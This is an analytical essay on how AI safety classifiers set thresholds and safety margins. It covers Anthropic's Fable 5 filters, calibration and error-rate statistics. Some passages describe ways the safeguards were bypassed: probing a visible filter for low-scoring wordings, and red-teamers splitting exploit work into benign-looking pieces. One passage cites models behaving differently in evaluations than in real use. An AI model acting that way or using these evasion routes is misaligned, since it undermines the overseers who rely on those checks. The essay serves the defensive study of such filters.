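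Attackers can find low-scoring wordings more easily if they learn which requests the filter flagged. Anthropic gave this as its reason for initially rerouting some AI development requests without telling users. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while it could target invisible ones more narrowly and with very few false positives. If that reasoning was right, a developer that tells users when their requests are flagged needs a wider margin or a better classifier.

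### The margin in Claude Fable 5

A diagram in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) arranges cybersecurity requests from benign through ambiguous to harmful. Ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, are clearly about cybersecurity but might serve defence. The classifiers block both ambiguous and harmful requests, so the harm boundary lies where the ambiguous ones begin. They also block a safety margin on the benign side, where requests are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. A second row of the diagram shows the same arrangement for Fable 5, with a much wider margin.

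In a later post, Anthropic listed what its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to do with four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until the company can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
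| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, secure coding | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

The margin here blocks requests that look harmless but may not be, as in the noise model. It also blocks some low-risk work that the company would rather allow, because a filter that let all of it through would also let through more high-risk work.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It routed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8.

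The 5% figure counts sessions with at least one flag, correct or mistaken, so it is not a false positive rate. A session may also contain many requests. If every session had ten requests and flags fell on them independently, a 5% session rate would mean the classifiers flagged about 0.5% of requests. But flags surely cluster, so a biologist might have seen one in nearly every session and a novelist in none. A single flag can also affect more than one answer, because in Claude's apps the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

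### The June bypass

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

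Anthropic sorts bypasses by how much they unlock. A minor bypass gets into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor, citing mainly the fact that weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

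Whether that reading is right depends on how one measures harm. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, so the demonstration was beyond the harm boundary if judged by type of task, but well short of it if judged by how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic prefers the second measure. On its draft scale for bypass severity, a bypass that takes an attacker no further than existing tools counts as merely informational.

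A boundary drawn in this way moves as other tools improve. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated more severe, but the same bypass would be rated zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. An operator who accepts this measure has to review the boundary and the margin regularly, even if the classifier and its scores stay the same.

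Anthropic still closed the gap by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. A wide safety margin had given the company some warning, so it could respond to an attack that, by its account, had not yet reached the most dangerous behaviour.

### The August biology update

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in early August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results, symptoms or school biology.

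Anthropic did more than raise a threshold to move the classifier's boundary towards the harmful side, the shift shown in the accompanying diagram. It rewrote the policy that defines which content the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the policy and retrained the classifier.

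Suppose the filter in the running example, which has a threshold of 1.67, has to block 85% fewer benign requests. If the operator only raises the threshold, to 2.45, the miss rate rises from 1% to about 6%. If retraining moves the average harmful score from 4 to 4.78, a threshold of 2.45 still misses only 1%. Anthropic said it had checked that its new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gave no miss rate for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more misses.

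The 85% figure is even harder to interpret because the rewritten policy may have changed both which requests Anthropic wants to block and how accurately the classifier finds them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic counts them as dual-use content that the classifier is supposed to catch. By that definition, when a vaccine researcher loses access to Fable for legitimate work, the blocked requests are neither false positives nor part of the safety margin.

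### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which the company released on 1 September, reports a "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity because the new model is more capable. The context suggests that the margin is wider than Opus 5's, though the card does not name the model it is compared with. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

Anthropic nevertheless expected Fable 5.1 to produce significantly fewer cybersecurity false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5. Another policy change partly explains this. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. In a sample of cybersecurity traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet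 5. In a separate test, the less restrictive Sonnet 5 did not catch every forbidden request about compiled programs.

Fable 5.1's classifiers achieved the highest possible result on Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests. That is reassuring about the kinds of request in the test, but it doesn't help choose the width of the margin, because a somewhat narrower margin might have caught everything too.

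Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents a single model in two versions, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the one anybody can use. On its help page, the company gives one description for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity even though the models can assist with routine tasks.

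The billing rules on the same page are a rough guide to where false positives remain. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered. It does this only in the areas where it reports its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, which are biology, copying the model's abilities and AI development, but not cybersecurity.

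### Complaints about blocked questions

Almost as soon as Fable 5 came out, users began sharing harmless questions that triggered its safeguards. Besides the question about protein, Silicon Canals reported that the model could not explain what a prion is without handing over to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the biology and cybersecurity filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but described Anthropic as consistent in using them.

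These examples show that the margin blocked some ordinary questions, but not how often, because people share only the questions that were refused. To estimate the false positive rate, outsiders would need a sample of everyday questions chosen before the results were known.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the complaints by arguing that Anthropic would not have released the model without its safeguards, so users would in practice have been using Opus all the time instead of falling back to it 5% of the time. He still wanted the company to reduce the fallback rate to 1% and then to 0.1%.

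That is a good defence of launching with a wide margin if a more precise classifier was not ready, but a weaker defence of keeping it. The August update suggests that a couple of months' work could remove most of the biology fallbacks, though without a miss rate, nobody outside the company can judge whether safety suffered. The defence is also little help to virologists, because Fable falls back on much of the work that matters to them.

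### Harmful requests that look benign

A margin helps catch harmful requests that score a little too low, but it does very little about those that score like ordinary traffic. The filter in the running example would let these through 95% of the time with the 1% margin and still 82% of the time with the 0.1% margin.

Attackers can produce such requests by splitting up a task. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that one was work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that were each defensive or educational, such as fixes with their tests or small utilities, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the safeguards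 blocked the request.

Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers needed help from a second, weaker model to get one, and in three of those the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had supplied. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own, in which case the testers gained little from Fable 5.1. But no choice of k can solve the problem of requests that are harmful only in combination, as these were. Each request was acceptable under the policy, so the classifier had not underestimated any of them.

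Other testers had less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones.

The usual defense against tasks split across requests is to review several requests together. Anthropic retains all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. Such a review may come after the attacker has the answers.

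### Training a model to avoid the threshold

A margin blocks borderline items. When the filter scores responses, a developer can instead train the model to write fewer borderline ones. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) presents one version of this training, called Boundary Guidance.

They start from a problem with ordinary safety training. If a developer rewards a model for getting its responses past a filter, the model may learn to write responses that score just under the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Their theorem explains why such responses are undesirable even with the best possible threshold. It assumes that as a response's score rises, blocking it becomes no less useful and showing it becomes no more useful. At the best threshold, the two options are equally useful. The system shows responses below the threshold and blocks those above it, so its choice is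 at least as useful farther from the threshold in either direction, and least useful at the threshold itself.

Ball and Haupt turned this into a reward for training,

R = u + |s − 0.5|,

where u is a separate model's rating of the response's quality, s is the filter's score and 0.5 is the threshold. They used it to train four open models on 7,880 prompts, of which 4,000 were jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. The filter was Llama Guard 2. GPT-4.1 then rated what the complete system returned, with helpfulness running from 1 to 4 and lower harmfulness scores being better:

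| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. Helpfulness changed little except in the smallest model, and the slight loss in the largest was not statistically significant. The result is promising because achieving the same safety with a wider margin would normally mean more refusals. However, it comes from a single training run per model and from responses of at most 96 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

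The method's performance depends heavily on the reward and the filter. When Ball and Haupt dropped the quality rating from the reward, the three larger models still did well, but the smallest began to refuse nearly everything and its helpfulness fell to 1.40. Two weaker filters also reduced harmfulness, but they lowered helpfulness considerably. With one of them, ShieldGemma-2B, Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10.

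In another variant, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful prompts in a more obviously harmful way, so that the filter would catch the answers more easily. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models because the filter missed some of these answers. The standard reward poses a milder version of this risk, since it also favours responses with very high scores over borderline ones.

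Ball and Haupt warn that training could produce more of the harmful responses that a filter confidently mistakes for safe content. Those responses already score far from the threshold, so the reward encourages them and a safety margin would not catch them. The reward is also tied to one filter and one threshold, and Ball and Haupt leave open what happens if the operator later replaces the filter. Widening the margin by moving the threshold would raise the same question, because responses the model learned to keep far from the old threshold might lie close to the new one.

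## Estimating the score distributions of harmful and benign requests

The running example assumes the operator knows both score distributions exactly, but with a real classifier, the operator has to estimate them from examples. Benign examples are plentiful because nearly all ordinary traffic is benign, but harmful ones have to come from testers, language models or past incidents. Every source over-represents some kinds of request, so two careful teams can measure different error rates for the same classifier at the same threshold.

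### Benign examples

A random sample of production traffic is usually the best source for estimating the score distribution of benign requests, because it has the service's own mix of requests, including typing errors and pasted documents. It also contains a few harmful requests, which inflate the estimated false positive rate. If a filter is already running, the sample lacks model responses to the requests that the filter blocked.

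A team without traffic can write or collect harmless prompts instead. These tend to be short, clear and obviously innocent, so they probably score lower than real benign traffic. Suppose their scores averaged −0.5 instead of 0 in the running example. The threshold that flags 0.1% of them would be 2.59, which would flag about 0.48% of real benign traffic.

Deliberately borderline prompts have the opposite bias. XSTest, a public test set, includes harmless prompts designed to provoke needless refusals. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models used as content moderators and found that even the more balanced ones raised more false alarms on XSTest than on ToxiChat, a set of dialogues.

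The false positive rate on borderline prompts differs from the rate across all benign traffic, but these prompts can account for most of the false positives. Suppose they make up 1% of benign traffic and their scores average 2. A threshold of 3 flags 15.9% of them and 0.14% of the rest. In total, it flags 0.29% of benign traffic, and more than half of the flagged prompts are borderline. To estimate the overall rate, an operator can measure the rate in each group separately and weight it by the group's share of benign traffic.

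### Harmful examples

Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, produce the examples closest to what a determined attacker would try. They adapt to the filter they are testing, so their requests score lower than ordinary misuse. They also repeat what works, so a thousand attempts may contain only a handful of distinct ideas. If the team saves only the successful attacks, the miss rate on the saved examples will be 100% however good the filter is, so the team has to record the failed attacks too.

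A language model can easily write thousands of harmful prompts, but they tend to share the model's phrasing and state their purpose openly. If the same model wrote the classifier's training data, the measured miss rate will probably be too low. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models' scores change when the same content is paraphrased, most of all in smaller models. A set of prompts written in one style can therefore understate the spread of scores for harmful requests.

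Confirmed misuse is the most realistic source, but an operator can confirm only misuse that a person or tool has detected. Suppose an archive holds only the harmful requests that the running example's classifier flagged at a threshold of 3. The miss rate measured on that archive at the same threshold would be zero, while the true rate is 15.9%. Other detectors also leave gaps. Some tools for finding images of child sexual abuse combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, and Tech Policy Press notes that these can miss images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A calibration set collected with such a tool would lack the images it missed.

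For a filter that scores responses, the model that wrote them also matters. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran guard models on responses from ten language models. The average gap between one guard's confidence and its accuracy was 10.5 percentage points on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 on responses from Solar. Whether the responses come from tests or live use may matter too. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. They studied agents on long tasks, so the result may not carry over to chat, but it is a reason to check responses collected in tests against responses from live use.

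Pooling prompts from different sources hides the differences between them. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of short attack prompts and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. A calibration set with equal numbers of each would give a miss rate of about 26%, which is wrong for both kinds of attack. It is more informative to keep a separate distribution for each source and set the threshold using the source whose prompts are most like the feared attacks.

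### From examples to error rates

The simplest method is to count how many benign examples reach the threshold and how many harmful ones fall short of it. This uses the empirical distribution, which assumes nothing about the shape of the true one, but it is unreliable where examples are scarce. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 benign examples contains 1.35 on average that score 3 or more. About a quarter of such samples contain none, which would give an estimated rate of zero.

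Kernel smoothing replaces each example with a small bell curve of width h, centred on the example's score. The estimated false positive rate at threshold t is the average of Φ((sᵢ − t)/h) over the benign scores sᵢ, so an example that scores 2.9 contributes a little to the rate above 3. This removes the jumps but makes the tails too thick. With 1,000 examples, a common rule of thumb gives a width of about 0.27. The estimate at a threshold of 3 then averages 0.19%, compared with a true rate of 0.135%, and at a threshold of 4 it is about 75% too high. Probabilities need to be converted to log-odds before smoothing, because a bell curve centred on 0.99 would extend past 1.

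An operator who is willing to assume a shape can fit one normal curve to the benign scores and another to the harmful ones. This takes only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each group:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ₀), miss rate = Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁),

where 0 stands for benign and 1 for harmful. With 1,000 benign examples, the standard error of the false positive rate at a threshold of 3 is about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for counting. Counting would need some twelve times as many examples to do as well. The gain comes entirely from the assumed shape, since the fit uses requests that score around 0 or 1 to predict how many score above 3. If the real tail is thicker than a normal one, the estimate will be precise and wrong.

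### Using traffic without labels

Traffic with no labels still carries some information, because its scores are a blend of the two distributions. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) models the density of all scores as

p(s) = (1 − π)p₀(s) + πp₁(s),

where π is the base rate and p₀ and p₁ are standard curves such as the normal or the gamma. One way to fit this mixture is to begin with a guess at the curves and use it to calculate the probability that each unlabelled request is harmful. The next step refits the curves, counting a request with a probability of 0.3 as three tenths of a harmful example and seven tenths of a benign one. The two steps repeat until the curves settle, while any labelled examples keep their labels.

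*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) extends the idea to the scores of several classifiers at once. In tests that included content moderation, its estimates of classifier performance had errors 5.1 times smaller than those of estimates from the labelled data alone.

The method has much less information to use when harm is very rare. Among a million requests in the running example, about 50 harmful and 32 benign ones score 4 or more, so the harmful group is just visible at the top. Below 2, there are about two harmful requests and 977,000 benign ones, and no analysis of unlabelled scores could detect the harmful two. The fitted model estimates their number from the upper half of the harmful curve by assuming that the lower half mirrors it. The model can also count requests from an unusual group of benign users as harmful. If 50 toxicology students sent homework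 questions that scored about 4, the estimated base rate could rise by half.

### Choosing which requests to label

Labels on high-scoring requests would show whether those 50 are students or attackers. In stratified sampling, the operator divides traffic into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band and weights the results by the band's size. If a band contains N requests and h of the n labelled ones are harmful, the band contains an estimated N·h/n harmful requests, and the rest are benign. Adding up the harmful and benign counts above and below a threshold gives estimates of both error rates.

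This is one way to spend 5,000 labels on a million requests in the running example:

| Score | Requests | Harmful requests among them | Labels | Harmful requests found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1,434 | 84 | 1,434 | 84 |
| 2 to 3 | 21,412 | 14 | 2,566 | 1.6 |
| Below 2 | 977,154 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 |

A random sample of 5,000 would contain an average of 0.5 harmful requests. Here the operator learns exactly how many harmful and benign requests score 3 or more. The count in the middle band is less certain because each harmful request found there represents about eight. The estimate of 14 therefore has a standard error of about 10.

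The number of harmful requests in the bottom band remains very uncertain. Even if all 1,000 labelled requests there were benign, the band could still contain as many as 2,900 harmful ones at 95% confidence, far more than the 98 in the other two bands. Labelled traffic can therefore measure a filter's false positive rate and precision well, but the operator depends on red-teaming and confirmed misuse to learn about harmful requests that score like ordinary ones.

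*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends stratified sampling for platforms that have to report how much violating content they catch. Content is grouped into bands by classifier score, and people label a sample from each band. A poor classifier makes the bands less useful but cannot bias the result, as long as people label some content from every band. An operator who skipped the lowest band would be assuming that it contains no harmful content.

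The savings also hold when the target is less rare. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of interviews with firms. With 60 labels from each of ten bands, the spread of estimated recall (the share of wage paragraphs caught) fell from 0.034 to 0.014, while the spread of estimated precision fell only from 0.045 to 0.036. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours a refinement called importance sampling, in which each item has its own chance of selection and a weight equal to one divided by that chance. This refinement usually reduces the error further and copes better with inconsistent labellers.

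### Turning scores into probabilities

Labelled examples can also correct a classifier's inaccurate probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds score by one number, T, chosen to make the observed labels as likely as possible. A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 because its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.3. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, so the predicted class never changes, as *UniGuard* (2026) notes.

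For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct for a different base rate. That correction requires adding a constant to the log-odds. Moving from a balanced training set to the running example's traffic lowers every log-odds by 9.2, which reduces the classifier's probability of harm at a score of 4 from 99.97% to the true 23%.

Isotonic regression can correct distortions that a single temperature can't. It sorts the labelled examples by score, groups them and calculates the harmful share of each group. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower share than the one before, it merges the two. Shares of 1%, 4%, 2% and 10% in equal-sized groups would become 1%, 3%, 3% and 10%. The result is a step function that never decreases. Isotonic regression needs more labels than temperature scaling, however, and with harm this rare, its estimates for low scores would be based on almost no harmful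 examples.

Calibration does not make the classifier better at separating harmful requests from benign ones. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(s) ≥ g(t) exactly when s ≥ t, so the rescaled classifier with threshold g(t) flags the same requests as the original with threshold t, and the ROC curve is the same. Isotonic regression is a slight exception because its flat steps give different scores the same value, which removes the thresholds between them. An operator who caps the false positive rate can skip calibration, but one who uses the cost rule needs it because that rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs.

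### Overconfidence in guard models

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine guard models on public test sets. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a guard's verdicts can be mostly correct even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

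Scaling with a single temperature often corrects much of this miscalibration. In Hu's comparison, which included six older general-purpose models, it reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Na used it to cut a small guard's error from 4.3% to 1.5%. For prompts, Liu and colleagues had more success with contextual calibration, which measures the guard's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" on a meaningless input and subtracts it. This method needs no labelled examples, but it can correct only a constant bias.

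Rescaling cannot separate tied scores. A reasoning guard that Na tested gave 99.8% of items a score of practically zero or one. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

A low calibration error is also a poor reason to choose a classifier. Of the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had an error of only 3% on harmful items, but it was extremely overconfident on benign ones, with an error of 73%, and flagged 85% of them. Hu's test sets are about half harmful, and calibration error is even less informative in real traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a program that calls everything safe with complete confidence has a calibration error of 0.01%. The calibration that matters for a threshold is that of the scores near it.

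### Wrong labels

Many teams put production traffic into the benign set without reading it. If 1 in 10,000 of these examples is harmful and correctly flagged, it adds 0.01 percentage points to the measured false positive rate. That hardly matters when the measured rate is 2%, but it is a fifth of a measured rate of 0.05%. At a threshold of 4, the filter in the running example flags 0.0032% of benign requests but 0.0082% of all traffic. Correcting this error takes little work, because a reviewer needs to read only the flagged examples.

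Benign examples in the harmful set do more damage. They are easily included by mistake, for instance when a red-teamer writes a prompt that is meant to be dangerous but asks for nothing harmful. If 2% of the harmful set is ordinary benign traffic, the measured miss rate at a threshold of 2 is 4.2% instead of 2.3%. An operator who wants to miss at most 1% of the set would have to lower the threshold from 1.67 to about 0 and block half of all benign requests. Reviewing the low-scoring harmful examples would reveal the problem, but a reviewer who knows that the filter missed them may be too quick to judge them benign. Mixing them with high-scoring examples avoids this bias.

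Public test sets have too many doubtful labels to measure very low error rates. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items under the test sets' own policies. After correction for chance, their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87. In a balanced set, the models would disagree with the labels on about 6% of items. If even a few of those labels are wrong, the errors could obscure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

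### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

OpenAI's (2026) model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), published on 16 November, separates offline from online evaluation. Offline evaluation uses examples with known labels, so it can measure the miss rate. Online evaluation runs the classifier on real uploads. Reviewers can measure its precision by checking the images it flags, but they can find its misses only by also examining images it passed.

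The labelled data came from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). Platforms recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, and use classifiers to find new ones. Past cases are images that someone has already found, so the miss rate could be higher on new material than on the labelled data.

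Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, online, the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first figure because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

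Results from early partners show how much precision depends on use. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while at invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The second figure may not mean that the classifier performed worse, because it counts bans instead of confirmed images and is not limited to high-confidence flags, and the two companies' base rates may differ.

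The offline results also show that a single score distribution for harmful images can hide differences between groups. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If each group's scores were normal with the same spread, the average score for images of Black children would be 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations lower. An overall miss rate would therefore depend on the mix of groups in the test set. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and point out that other developers publish no such figures, so their classifiers may have similar gaps. A lower threshold would catch more of these images but also cause more false alarms, and only a better classifier would close the gap without adding false alarms.

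### Anthropic's self-assessment study

When labels are too expensive, a stronger classifier's outputs can replace them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Prompted by a short added instruction, Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

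Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Claude Fable 5 against a stronger classifier. With false positives at 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for refusing requests, because when one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right. It is more tolerable for a preliminary screen that gives each flag a priority.

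The 78% is recall relative to the stronger classifier, so it doesn't count harms that both systems miss. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 80% of all harmful conversations and flags nothing by mistake. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that 80%, or about 62% of the total. Its true recall is about 62% if it misses everything the stronger classifier misses, and about 82% if it catches all of it. The lower end seems more likely when the two systems are language models that share training data or a policy, because both may miss harm disguised in the same way.

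The comparison can also understate the accuracy of self-assessment. When self-assessment correctly passes a conversation that the stronger classifier flagged by mistake, the comparison counts a miss. If the stronger classifier also supplies the benign labels, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment detects counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. To find what both systems miss, the operator needs harmful conversations from another source, such as red-team attacks, user reports or a random sample of conversations that neither system flagged.

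## How many examples a threshold guarantee needs

A filter that catches all 100 harmful examples in a test may still have a true miss rate well above zero. A filter that misses 2% of harmful requests would catch all 100 in 13% of such tests. The number of examples needed depends on how low an error rate a team wants to claim, how confident it wants to be, and whether it used the same examples to choose the threshold.

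### A test with no misses

If a filter misses a share p of harmful requests, the chance that it misses none of n independent examples is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a filter misses none of n harmful examples, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is approximately 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. By the exact calculation, the team needs 299 harmful examples with no misses to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, and 2,995 to support a claim of at most 0.1%.

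*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight test suites that measure how often a model produces harmful output. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100, so even a perfect result on it leaves an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harmful output. StrongREJECT, one of the suites, has 313 prompts, and a model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect result on it 73% of the time.

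The bound applies only to the kind of requests that the examples represent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) adds that examples that share an author or source prompt may not be independent, and that the team must fix the number of examples in advance. A team that keeps testing until the results look good needs a different method.

The same formula applies to false positives. To support a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, an operator needs 5,990 benign requests with none flagged. A busy service receives that many in minutes, whereas collecting 299 independent attacks could take a red team months.

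### A test with some misses

When the filter misses k of n examples, the Clopper–Pearson method finds the miss rate U at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The solution is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a lower limit on a success rate.

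| Misses | Upper bound with 300 examples | Examples needed to support "at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 5 | 3.47% | 1,049 |

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail. For two misses in 300 examples, it runs from 0.08% to 2.39%. Accepting less confidence lowers the upper bound only slightly. A table in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a bound of 0.8% for no misses in 300 examples at 90% confidence.

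Even a large test can leave a wide range of plausible miss rates if it finds few misses. A Redwood classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious sentences, an observed miss rate of 0.08%, but the 95% upper bound is 0.26%, about three times as high.

### Choosing and testing on the same examples

These bounds assume that the team fixed the threshold before seeing the test results. If the team instead sets it at the lowest score among the n harmful examples, the pessimistic threshold described earlier, the filter misses none of those examples by construction, but it will miss an average of 1/(n + 1) of new harmful requests.

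With 100 examples, the true miss rate averages about 1% across samples, but in one sample out of 20 the lowest score is so high that the rate exceeds 2.95%. A team that wants 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 1% therefore needs 299 examples here too.

Allowing a few misses doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the team picks the highest threshold that misses only k of its n examples. The observed miss rate is k/n, but the expected rate on new requests is (k + 1)/(n + 1). The difference is small on average, but the true rate can easily exceed a cap that the observed rate meets.

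Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 examples from N(0,1) and 500 from N(2,1). For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the N(0,1) examples. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true false positive rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

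Choosing among several classifiers makes the problem worse. Suppose a team tests 20 filters on 299 harmful examples, and each filter has a true miss rate of 1%. If their misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one filter catches all 299. The team would probably pick that filter and report a bound of 1%, but the bound is valid only for a filter chosen before the test. Testing the chosen filter on a fresh set solves this problem but requires more examples.

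### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues make the threshold strict enough to allow for chance variation in the sample. Their umbrella algorithm, which works with any classifier that gives a score, caps one error rate at α and lets the operator choose δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding that cap. To cap false positives, the operator first sets aside n benign examples not used in training and sorts their scores from lowest to highest.

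Consider a threshold just above the kth-lowest score. It breaks the cap only if that score is below the point that 1 − α of all benign requests fall under. For this to happen, at least k of the n examples must fall under that point, which has a probability of

v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n.

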